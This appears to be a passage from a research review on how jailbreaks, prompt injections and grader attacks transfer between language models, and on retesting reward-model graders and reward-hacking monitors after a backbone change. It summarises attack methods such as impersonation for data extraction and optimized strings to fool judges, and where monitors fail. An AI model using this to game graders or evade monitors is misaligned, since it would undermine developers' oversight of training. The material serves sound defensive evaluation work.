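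Beigi and colleagues' method worked with more than one language model. Sycophancy fell from 67.6% with ordinary training to 36.4% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 66.2% to 35.1% on Qwen2.5 7B. The method also reduced the other two kinds of hacking on both models. But these runs don't test a finished auditor on a new reward model. The auditor reads raw activations, as ordinary probes do, so it would probably fail on a reward model with a different backbone. Training an auditor on anchored representations from a Llama reward model and trying it on a Qwen reward model would combine the two lines of research and test transfer much more directly than any of the chat-model results do.

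### Monitors that read text

A monitor that reads text avoids the problem of incompatible activations. It can be an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether another model has cheated, so moving it to a new backbone only requires sending the same prompt to a different model. Such a monitor is also a grader, but it is used to detect hacking rather than to reward good answers.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and tested six monitors from five model families on 5,021 transcripts from six of those datasets. Each monitor received the same prompt and estimated the probability that the transcript contained reward hacking. The table uses a 50% threshold for every monitor. Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps.

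| Monitor | AUROC | Honest transcripts flagged | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.2% | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96.0% | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93.6% | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.0% | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 81.7% | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The sixth monitor, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an AUROC of 96.0%, but its provider withdrew it before the team could test it on MALT.

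The prompt worked to some degree on every model, unlike most raw probes. But with the same prompt and threshold, one monitor flagged 2.2% of honest transcripts and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. A new threshold would reduce GPT-5 Nano's false alarms, but its lower AUROC means it also ranks transcripts less accurately.

The best monitor also depended on the data. The four strongest monitors in the table were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets, while GPT-5 Nano was 9 points more accurate and had the highest accuracy on those two. Their tool-use transcripts differ from the rest in length, format, type of hacking and labeling, so the results don't show which difference caused the change.

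Even a simple change to the input had different effects on different monitors. Many transcripts include the reasoning the monitored model wrote before answering. Removing it raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 monitor from 77.9% to 84.9%, but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 97.7% to 95.0% and left that of GPT-5 Nano unchanged at 81.6%. The tests on the 4-billion-parameter monitor used a larger set of transcripts, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other two.

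Quan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small Qwen monitor on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each dataset in turn. The average AUROC rose from 85.9% to 89.5%. The largest gain was on a set of coding and literary tasks, from 74.5% to 98.4%. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks with flawed scoring rules, AUROC fell from 86.9% to 72.9%.

Training transferred even less well to another format. Fine-tuning on open-ended transcripts raised the monitor's AUROC from 78.3% to 99.7% on other transcripts from the same datasets. On multiple-choice examples of hacking, the same training lowered it from 58.7% to 44.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

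## What predicts whether an attack or defense will transfer?

Models that resemble each other often share weaknesses, but no measure of resemblance reliably predicts transfer. The main candidates for predicting it are whether the models share a family or a training recipe, and how similar their internal representations and answers are. Most of the evidence concerns attacks on chat and image models. Few experiments have tried to predict which defenses will transfer, and the main one used chat models, not graders.

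### Family name

A model's family is the easiest predictor to check, but it can be a poor guide to vulnerability. For *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer and colleagues built jailbreaks on 20 chat models and tried them on undefended Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The choice of target mattered far more than its relationship to the model the attack was built on. Attacks built on other models succeeded 23% to 47% of the time on Mistral but never more than 5% of the time on Llama 3. The most effective attacks on Mistral came from Qwen 1.5 7B, slightly ahead of those from Zephyr (45%), a fine-tuned version of Mistral.

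Even systems with identical weights can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to the same attacks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. The attacks' success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, depending on the system prompt.

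### Similar representations

Two models' hidden states have no common coordinates, but researchers can still compare which prompts each model represents as similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did this for 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They ran the same prompts through every model and found each prompt's k nearest neighbors, the prompts with the closest hidden states. Each prompt has a link to each of its neighbors. If A is the set of links in one model and B is the set in the other,

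similarity = (number of links in both A and B) / (number of links in A or B)

Suppose each of four prompts has one nearest neighbor in each model, so each model has four links. If the models share three links, each has one link of its own, which makes five different links in all. The similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Rotating or rescaling a model's hidden states doesn't change which prompts are neighbors, so it doesn't change the score.

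Angell and colleagues compared models' representations using 10,000 ordinary instructions and 100 neighbors for each. They also tested 10,329 attack prompts on every model and compared the results for 380 pairs of models. Pairs with very similar representations never showed weak transfer, so high similarity was a good reason to expect transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so low similarity was not a good reason to rule it out. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

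The 380 pairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because they count every two models twice, once in each direction, and each model appears in 38 of them. Angell and colleagues took the hidden states from a point 80% of the way through each model because that depth predicted transfer best. The measure might predict transfer less well on new models with the depth fixed in advance.

### Ranking attacks and counting successes

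The transfer score in that comparison is an AUROC, not a success rate. Angell and colleagues sampled ten replies to each attack prompt, and another language model rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. An attack's strength on the source model is the average rating of its replies there. The attack succeeds on the target model if at least one reply there scores 0.5 or more. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed.

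Suppose only 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed on one target, and they are the 10 strongest on the source. Strength on the source then predicts success on the target with an AUROC of 100%. On a second target, 900 of the attacks might succeed, with success unrelated to strength on the source. The AUROC would then be 50%, although the second target is far more vulnerable.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that two models share an unusual weakness either. The attack prompts combined 33 strategies with 313 harmful requests. If some strategies work better on almost every model, a prompt's strength on one model will help predict its success on another. This may be why some pairs of dissimilar models had high AUROCs.

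In a second experiment, which measured success more directly, Angell and colleagues made three pairs of models from different families more alike through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Each student was trained on its teacher's answers to ordinary instructions and its own earlier refusals of harmful requests. In the pair that changed most, a Qwen student's similarity to its Gemma teacher rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which corresponds to an increase in shared neighbors from about 44% to 59%. After distillation, attacks that were strong on a student worked better on its teacher in all three pairs.

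The distillation experiment is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity of the models' representations themselves. But distillation also made the students' answers more like the teachers', so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar representations from that of similar behavior. Representational similarity rose early in training and then leveled off, and the increase in transfer didn't closely follow this pattern.

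### Similarity across families

Wertheizer and colleagues found that greater similarity between models went with more attack transfer within families but less between them. Their main similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, compares how two models represent the same harmful prompts relative to one another. Its rank correlation with the success of transferred attacks was +0.91 within families and −0.34 between them. Three other measures showed the same reversal, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 between them.

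These figures come from only the 13 models left after outliers were excluded. One of the three families, labeled "Eastern," appears to combine models from several Chinese developers.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Angell and colleagues compared representations of ordinary prompts and measured how well one model ranked a fixed set of attacks for another. Wertheizer and colleagues compared representations of harmful prompts and counted how often optimized attacks succeeded. Success rates depend heavily on how vulnerable the target is, as the Mistral and Llama figures show. If the most vulnerable models happened to differ from the rest, that alone could produce a negative correlation between families.

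Representation similarity may therefore help a team predict shared attacks when it replaces one Llama backbone with another, but the evidence for a move from Llama to Qwen is contradictory.

### Similar behavior

Helm and colleagues compare models by their answers, so they don't need access to weights or hidden states. They send the same prompts to every model, and a separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers getting similar lists. If d₁ to d_m are the distances between two models' answers to m prompts, the distance between the models is

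D = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_m²) / m)

With two prompts and distances of 0.3 and 0.5, D is √0.17, or about 0.41.

They used this to choose defenses for 82 chat models from 24 providers. Each defense was a single example of a harmful request and a refusal, inserted before the user's prompt. They collected 220 such examples, found the one that worked best on each of 23 models, and tested those examples on other models. For 30 of these targets, they could compare the defense from the behaviorally nearest model with one from a model by the same provider.

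Each defense was measured by how far it lowered the attacks' success rate, using two judges. A keyword judge counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 30 refusal phrases. A language-model judge decided whether the reply gave real help.

| Source of the defense | Drop in attack success, keyword judge | Drop in attack success, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviorally nearest model | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
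| Model from the same provider | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Difference | 4.1 points (p = 0.004) | 0.9 points (p = 0.04) |

Behavior was the better predictor under both judges, but its advantage was small, especially under the judge that checked for real help. Under the keyword judge, the defense from the model nearest in behavior did better on 14 targets and worse on 8, with 8 ties. On this measure, a defense from the same provider did no better than one from a randomly chosen model.

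The result also depends on the distance measure. The team used cross-validation to choose between using D directly and first compressing the distances into a map with a few dimensions. With maps of four or more dimensions, the advantage over a defense from the same provider was no longer statistically significant under the language-model judge.

The quality of a defense may matter more than how closely its source model matches the target. On the 15 targets that received all the defenses, the nearest model's defense lowered attack success by an average of 27.6 points under the keyword judge, while using the best single defense on all 15 would have lowered it by 28.2. Under the language-model judge, both reductions were 15.0 points. The team could identify the best defense only after testing them all, but it wasn't a rare exception, since one of the 220 examples was the best choice for about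 40% of the targets.

The defenses also made models refuse more harmless requests. On the models the team had chosen them for, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 68% to 47%, as scored by the language-model judge. In a check on 11 models, the drop in harmless requests answered was about as large as the drop in successful attacks. Much of what transferred may therefore have been a general tendency to refuse.

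A model's behavior can help predict how vulnerable it is. Helm and colleagues could estimate a new model's overall attack success rate more accurately from its answers to five prompts than from the average for its provider. A team could use such estimates to decide which models most need a defense, but not which defense to use.

### Attacks from robust models

Transfer between two models often depends on the direction, which neither similarity measure captures because both give the same value either way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) compared AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) using 2,679 attacks from a public competition. The 44 attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the comparison, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had fooled Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, never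 worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

An attack that defeats a robust model is probably strong in general, so success against difficult targets may predict transfer better than similarity between models does. Probes showed a related asymmetry, since they transferred poorly to weak models. Attacks collected on a weak model are therefore an easy test of a defense. A hardened grader could resist them all and still fail against attacks that had defeated a stronger model.

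### Shared defense recipes

Two models that go through the same kind of hardening may keep the same weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image models, using pixel changes too small to notice easily.

Sharing an architecture did little to help attacks transfer between an ordinary image classifier and a hardened one. Seven kinds of attack built on the ordinary classifier worked on the hardened one only 0.4% to 2.2% of the time. The same kinds of attack built on the hardened classifier worked on the ordinary one 1.4% to 6.4% of the time.

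They then tested systems that answer questions about pictures. The systems used the same language model but different image encoders, the component that turns a picture into numbers. One encoder was the ordinary version of CLIP, a widely used model, and the other three were hardened versions. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

| Attack built on | Ordinary CLIP | FARE (hardened) | TeCoA (hardened) | SimCLIP (hardened) |
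|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

Hardening cut the success rate of direct attacks on the encoders to less than half the rate on ordinary CLIP. But attacks that succeeded on one hardened encoder often succeeded on the others. Transferred attacks succeeded 43% to 91% as often as direct attacks on the same encoder. For four hardened classifiers with different architectures, the range was 10% to 32%, and the average success rate was only 5.8%. The encoders may share more weaknesses because they have the same architecture as well as similar hardening.

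The problem was much worse for purifiers, which clean a picture before it reaches a classifier. Eight purifiers gave good protection against an ordinary attack on the classifier. When Wang and colleagues built the attack to survive a ninth purifier, it succeeded against the other eight 58% to 96% of the time. All the systems used the same classifier, which made transfer easier. Even so, attacks built to survive a simple blurring filter worked only 7% to 13% of the time against four of the stronger purifiers.

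A developer who used one defense on every model could therefore give them all the same weakness, even if each model became safer on its own. A committee of graders hardened in the same way could also share a weakness. But Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between different kinds of defense, so their results don't show how much safety a developer would gain by mixing defenses.

### Moving written defenses between models

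A defense made of written instructions can be given to any language model, but the model still has to follow them. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) studied agents that hold someone's private information while another agent tries to obtain it. They alternated between searching for better attacks and searching for better defensive instructions, using GPT-4.1 mini as the defending model.

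The first attack pretended the person had consented, and the first defense required confirmation. The second attack impersonated the person, and the second defense added a detailed procedure for checking identity. Zhang and Yang then applied both defenses, unchanged, to five other models. The table shows a leakage score that depends on how much the agent reveals and how soon. The score is 100% if the agent reveals everything in its first action and zero if it reveals nothing, and an item revealed in the second action counts for 37%.

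| Defending model | First attack, basic instructions | First attack, first defense | Second attack, first defense | Second attack, second defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (original) | 76.0% | 2.5% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.1% | 29.3% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
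| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The first defense helped every model, though it helped GPT-4.1 nano much less than the rest. The more detailed second defense helped GPT-4.1 and Gemini but added almost nothing on the other three. Zhang and Yang conclude that defenses transferred less well than attacks, and suggest that weaker models couldn't follow the second defense's long procedure. If so, a model's ability to follow instructions would predict transfer better than its family, since the defense worked on GPT-4.1 but not on GPT-4.1 nano. But the second attack was much less effective on the new models, so the second defense had less leakage to prevent. The comparison uses only five scenarios.

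Zhang and Yang also repeated the search for a second defense. With the same models as before, the new defense allowed 6.6% leakage on GPT-4.1 mini, close to the original 7.1%. Leakage on GPT-4.1 mini rose to 23.3% when the search used GPT-4.1 nano as the defending model, and to 20.7% when it used nano as the attacker instead. Developing a defense against weaker attacks may therefore be as harmful as developing it on a different model.

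In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) compared simpler prompt defenses on two chat models. Asking the model to paraphrase the user's request before answering lowered attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. Reminding the model to refuse harmful requests lowered attack success by 40 percentage points on both.

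These results are weak evidence because each figure comes from only 20 prompts. The increase on Mistral amounts to two more successful attacks. The judge also counted refusals written with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. In the study's larger test without defenses, at least 49 of the 102 apparent successes on Llama 3.1 8B were such refusals, so the true starting rate in the small test may have been well below 45%.

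### Retraining a defense on another model

The results of a training recipe can vary just as much between models. Besides testing their own method, Wertheizer and colleagues retrained four published defenses on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. One of them, RMU, left the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral at 33.9%, almost the same as without a defense. Another, Circuit Breakers, stopped nearly all the attacks on both models but turned 77% of Llama 3's replies to harmless prompts into gibberish, compared with 22% of Mistral's. A third, CRL, made all of Mistral's replies to harmless prompts unusable with its default settings, so the team had to change them.

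*AnchorRep* depends on a setting for how strongly training pushes the two models' representations apart, which was 0.7 for Mistral and 2.0 for Llama 3. On Mistral, a setting of 0.7 increased refusals on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts by 4 percentage points, compared with 49 points at 1.4 and 76 points at 0.18. All three settings stopped nearly all the transferred attacks, so a team that reused another model's setting and measured only attack success wouldn't notice the extra refusals.

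### Have researchers tested these predictors on graders?

Studies have tested model family more than the other factors, with mixed results. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) studied judges that grade images as well as text. Images altered using small LLaVA and Qwen models also raised scores from larger models in the same families. But *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) found that altered figures in scientific papers raised review scores from models with other architectures, including some several times larger than the model used to build the attack. Using a model from a different family therefore doesn't guarantee protection.

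Results for text are less uniform. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) found that style changes tuned to one judge often transferred poorly to others, and that transfer between two judges depended on which one the changes were tuned to. This is another reason to doubt that a symmetric similarity score could be enough to predict transfer.

None of the studies of representation similarity described here used graders. The correlations between judges' errors in an earlier section are a natural measure of behavioral similarity, but they come from ordinary answers, and those studies didn't check whether judges with more similar errors are vulnerable to more of the same attacks. Bukharin and colleagues found different weaknesses in two reward models with the same backbone, data and recipe, so a shared recipe doesn't guarantee shared weaknesses. Protection can also depend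 on the balance of attacks in the training pool, as it did for Omni-Judge, and comparing two models wouldn't reveal that balance.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether the similarity measures predict transfer between graders. They would take a dozen or more graders, including several with the same backbone, and measure how similar their hidden states and scores are on ordinary answers. They would then build attacks on each grader, try them on all the others, and record success rates in both directions. Gradient alignment would be harder to include, because gradients are difficult to compare between language models. To learn about defenses as well, they would need to harden every grader with the same recipe and check whether similar graders benefited by similar amounts.

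## Must a grader be tested again when its backbone changes?

A team usually has to test a grader again when its backbone changes, because no measure of similarity between two models can yet show that the new grader is as robust as the old one. The team can reuse its labeled answers, attack lists and test code, so the second round should take much less work than the first. How much to repeat depends on what changed and on whether a policy will train against the grader.

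### Why the old result isn't enough

Graders differ widely in robustness, and their ordinary accuracy doesn't show how robust they are. The simple recipe that protected Li and colleagues' Qwen judge failed on Omni-Judge, yet both hardened judges accepted almost every correct answer. A team that replaced the hardened Qwen judge with the hardened Omni-Judge and checked only correct answers would have seen no difference.

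Ordinary verdicts can also change between versions of one model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept two judging prompts fixed and changed only the model. The judges graded how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and a grade counted as correct if it matched a person's exactly. These are three of the changes under the simpler prompt, with accuracy averaged over two datasets:

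| Change | Correct before | Correct after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 38% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 48% | 49% | 2.3% |

Llama 3.1 was much more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but it got wrong about 29% of the judgments that Llama 3 had got right (6.7 out of 23.4). Yu and colleagues describe the last column as a share of the older model's correct judgments, but it must be a share of all judgments. If GPT-5 mini had got wrong only 28% of the judgments that GPT-4o mini got right, its accuracy would have been at least 42%, not 37%. Read as a share of all judgments, the column shows that GPT-5 mini got almost half of them wrong. With the second prompt, which uses a detailed rubric, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than GPT-4o mini.

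*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. The worst result came from a minor update, Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, which didn't change the model's size. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one.

When the grader's backbone changed from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the average score barely changed, but the ranking of proposals changed a lot. Turnover in the top 30% was 35 percentage points higher than when the same version scored the proposals twice. The new ranking may have been an improvement, since Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better. Even so, a cutoff chosen for Gemma 3's scores would no longer select the same proposals.

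Both studies measured ordinary judgments, not resistance to attack. They are good evidence that a new version can get cases wrong that the old one got right, but they don't show how often an update weakens a grader's defenses.

### What a team can reuse

The main argument against full retesting is that human labels take time and money to collect. RAND, a research organization, found that an automated grader sometimes matched or beat nonexpert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. A team that collected new human labels after every update would lose much of those savings.

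But old labels remain valid when the backbone changes, because they describe the answers rather than the grader. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested versions 1.13 and 1.14 of Jev, the commercial decision model from an earlier section, as a reward for training chat models to refuse harmful requests. Rescoring all 4,324 of their test items with the new version cost $0.14. New labels are needed mainly for new kinds of answers, such as those a fresh attack search finds.

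Lee and colleagues' results also support the second argument for reuse, that a grader's behavior sometimes carries over. The two versions of Jev agreed on at least 98.2% of the items in every dataset. In one set of 267 harmful responses, the old version confidently passed 30 as safe and the new version passed 29. The earlier results would have been a good guide here, but the team knew that only because it reran the tests. The new version also kept the old one's weakness, so their close agreement doesn't mean the new version is safe.

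The GPT mini and Mistral results show that a team can't safely assume models from the same family will make similar judgments. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organization, did find very similar judgments among models from some developers, especially Anthropic.

Retesting may also lead a team to react to noise. Lee and colleagues had used 100 labeled examples to set a confidence threshold of 0.93 for Jev. Applying the same rule to the new version would have lowered the threshold to 0.86, but only because of one or two examples. The old threshold still met their accuracy target, so they kept it. A team can therefore retest a grader without retuning everything.

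### A test sequence

Six tests cover the main ways a changed grader can fail. Each addresses a failure that researchers have observed, but their order and combination rest on judgment, since none of the studies discussed here tried the whole sequence.

1. Run the old and new graders on labeled answers, both right and wrong, and compare them answer by answer. This catches a grader that no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, or that resists attacks only by rejecting nearly everything.
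2. Run the old attacks, the ones that the previous defense targeted. This shows whether the hardening worked on the new backbone at all, which ordinary answers can't reveal.
3. Run attacks found on other model families. Only this test exposed the simple recipe's failure on Omni-Judge.
4. Search for new attacks on the new grader. Existing lists may omit weaknesses that only this grader has. An unsuccessful search means little if the method is weak, so the team should also check that the same search can find attacks on an undefended version.
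5. Recalibrate the thresholds of any detectors and retrain probes that read raw activations. A stale monitor can fail even when the grader itself passes every other test.
6. Train a policy briefly against the grader and track its quality with an independent measure, such as known correct answers. This catches exploits that a policy finds but the lists and searches miss, as with General-Verifier.

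For the ordinary cases, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on 48 proposals that people have already reviewed. If more than half of the scores fall on one value, or the scores barely separate sound proposals from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use the new judge. If the old and new judges' rankings differ more than two rankings from the same version do, the team should rescore everything that matters. If only the general level of the scores has shifted, and more than 10% of proposals cross the cutoff, recalibrating the scores should be enough.

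The audit is a useful first check, but it can underestimate a change. When the backbone changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of the audit's 48 proposals crossed the cutoff, compared with 33% in a larger test. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, and they haven't validated the audit for a change of model family.

Detector thresholds need to be set separately for each grader because graders use their scales differently. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes judges that rate suspicion from 0 to 10. Each judge gets its own threshold for each training environment, set so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest examples.

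### What a training run adds

Lee and colleagues' experiments show why tests on fixed answers can't replace a training run. The grader, Jev, estimates the probability that a response is harmful. In one version of the training, the reward was 1 minus that probability, and in another it was 1 if the probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Both versions used the same grader, so any test of the grader alone would have given the same result.

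The researchers tracked confident misses, meaning harmful responses that Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence. They measured these as a share of all responses to harmful prompts and as a share of the harmful responses. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 responses to harmful prompts, of which 100 are harmful and 20 are confident misses. After training, 20 of 1,000 are harmful and 10 are confident misses. Confident misses have risen from 20% to 50% of the harmful responses but fallen from 2% to 1% of all responses. Training has reduced the harm that the grader detects faster than the harm it misses, but the policy is still safer because it gives fewer harmful responses and fewer confident misses.

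With the probability reward, confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in the main run on Llama 3.1 8B. With the all-or-nothing reward, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so someone who looked only at that benchmark would have approved the training.

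The independent measure can miss harm too. Lee and colleagues measured harm with two other models, Qwen3Guard and GPT-OSS 120B, that did not affect the reward. When they replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, GPT-OSS detected a significant rise in confident misses in one of two runs, from 0.95% to 2.01%, but Qwen3Guard detected none. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

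People are a better but imperfect check. Two annotators reviewed 200 responses from late in training, and their final labels identified 10 confident misses by Jev. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the 10. But the annotators often disagreed, and they hadn't both labeled any of the 10 as harmful, so these may be borderline cases. Tasks with known correct answers avoid much of this problem.

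### Reward Auditor

Zang and colleagues designed Reward Auditor, released in December 2025, to test statistically whether a reward model suits particular conditions. It checks whether a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo in the prompt, makes the reward model less confident in the right choice.

For each preference pair, let M be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct ranking, σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), and let M′ be the same probability after the change. The loss of confidence is d = M − M′, and the effect size is

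e = (average of d) / (standard deviation of d)

If the change has no real effect, the original and altered versions are interchangeable, so each d could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The test therefore flips the signs at random B times. It counts how often the flipped data give a test statistic, e × √N for N pairs, at least as large as the real one. If this happens c times, the p-value is

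p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

The reward model fails if p is below the chosen significance level and e is above a margin that the team considers tolerable.

Suppose five pairs lose 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. The average loss is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.057, so e is about 2.1. Of the 32 possible sign patterns, only the one with five losses gives a result this large, so p is about 1/32, or 0.03.

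Testing many kinds of change makes false alarms more likely. With 10 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Reward Auditor adjusts its significance thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses it reports.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with five changes to prompts and five to responses. On chat data, 22 of the 26 lost a significant amount of confidence under at least one change. Of two 8-billion-parameter models from the same Skywork series, the one built on Qwen3 was significantly affected by 2 of the 10 changes, and the one built on Llama 3.1 by 6. This is only one pair, but a team could miss such a difference if it reused one model's results for the other.

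The method needs preference pairs with known correct rankings, altered versions of those pairs for which the rankings are still correct, and numerical scores from the grader. It doesn't need the grader's weights or the previous grader. For a judge that answers only "Yes" or "No", the method would need the probabilities of those answers.

The results may also help predict what happens in training. Zang and colleagues trained policies with 10 of the reward models, once under normal conditions and once with altered prompts and responses. The alterations degraded policies more when the reward model had a higher measured risk (rank correlation −0.881). But the researchers chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would in a random sample.

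Reward Auditor covers ordinary changes, not attacks. Its effect size can also understate a rare but severe weakness. If 1% of pairs lose 0.9 and the rest lose nothing, the effect size is only 0.10, even though a policy might learn to exploit that 1%.

A grader can also pass Reward Auditor by failing to react to any edit. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), judges scored 0.945 on ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 on responding to edits that changed the quality they were judging. Reward Auditor should therefore supplement the comparison on labeled answers, not replace it.

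### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a team examines 300 independent answers from a policy and finds none that exploits the new grader. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The result is therefore compatible with a rate of almost 1 in 100. When the question is how often training collapses, each whole run counts as one trial. Li and colleagues' hardened judge had no collapses in 10 runs on MATH, which gives a bound of

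p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Now suppose that 0.1% of the policy's answers exploit the grader. A test of 300 answers would find none of them 74% of the time (0.999^300). But a policy that writes 8,000 answers during training, as in Li and colleagues' runs, would produce about eight exploits if the rate stayed the same. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^8000 ≈ 99.97%

Lee and colleagues' runs each produced 76,800 responses, enough for about 77 exploits at the same rate.

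A single exploit doesn't ruin a training run, but if the policy learns to repeat it, the 0.1% rate measured in a fixed test no longer applies. A low rate in such a test therefore doesn't show that the grader is safe to train against.

A larger fixed test can't easily solve this. For the chance of one or more exploits in 8,000 answers to stay below 5%, the exploit rate would have to be under about 0.00064%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 467,000 answers with no exploits.

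These calculations assume that the test answers are independent and typical of what the policy writes. A list of known attacks isn't such a sample, so the failure of 300 known attacks is weak evidence that the grader resists other kinds. Answers to the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts.

### How much to repeat after each kind of change

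The second column of this table gives evidence from the studies, and the third is a judgment about the least a team should do:

| Change | Relevant evidence | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Duan's probes lost little accuracy, but on chat models, not graders | Ordinary cases, old attacks and detector thresholds |
| New version, same family | In the three changes above, 2.3% to 28% of judgments went from right to wrong (Yu and colleagues) | The same, plus outside attacks, and a watched training run if the grader trains a policy |
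| Another size, same family | Optimized strings raised scores by 0.61 on a small grader and 0.06 on a larger one (Tiwari and colleagues) | The full sequence |
| Fine-tuning | A fine-tuned judge accepted one trick on 63% of problems, and the original on 13% (Lyu and colleagues) | The full sequence |
| New family | One recipe left failure rates of 0.4% and 32.3% (Li and colleagues) | New hardening, then the full sequence |
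| New prompt template | One attack succeeded 0% to 73% of the time on the same Llama judge, depending on the prompt (Li, Xu and colleagues) | The full sequence |

The suggestion for quantization is the least certain, because good results for probes don't show that a grader's own defenses still work after quantization. If any of the three tests gives a noticeably different result, the team should continue with the rest. A grader that only evaluates finished systems, with nobody trying to fool it, may need little more than the comparison on ordinary cases.

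The effect of a new prompt can also depend on the model's version. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of Mistral Small 3.2's scores but made no difference to version 3.1.

Lee and colleagues propose a similar rule. After a version update, they would repeat the tests on fixed answers, check that the old threshold still works, and monitor training runs that use the new version. After a switch to a different judge, they would repeat everything, including the human audit. Their evidence for the lighter procedure comes from one update of one judge.

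### What developers and official bodies say

Official guidance asks evaluators to validate their graders, but there seems to be little published advice on which checks to repeat when a grader's backbone changes. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends comparing automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, checking the grader for bias and calibration, and using the same grader throughout a comparison. Using the same grader avoids the problem only while that grader remains available, and Quan and colleagues lost access to one of their six monitors partway through their study.

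UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, advises testing how reliable a grader is on the specific task before relying on it. NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. It sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge."

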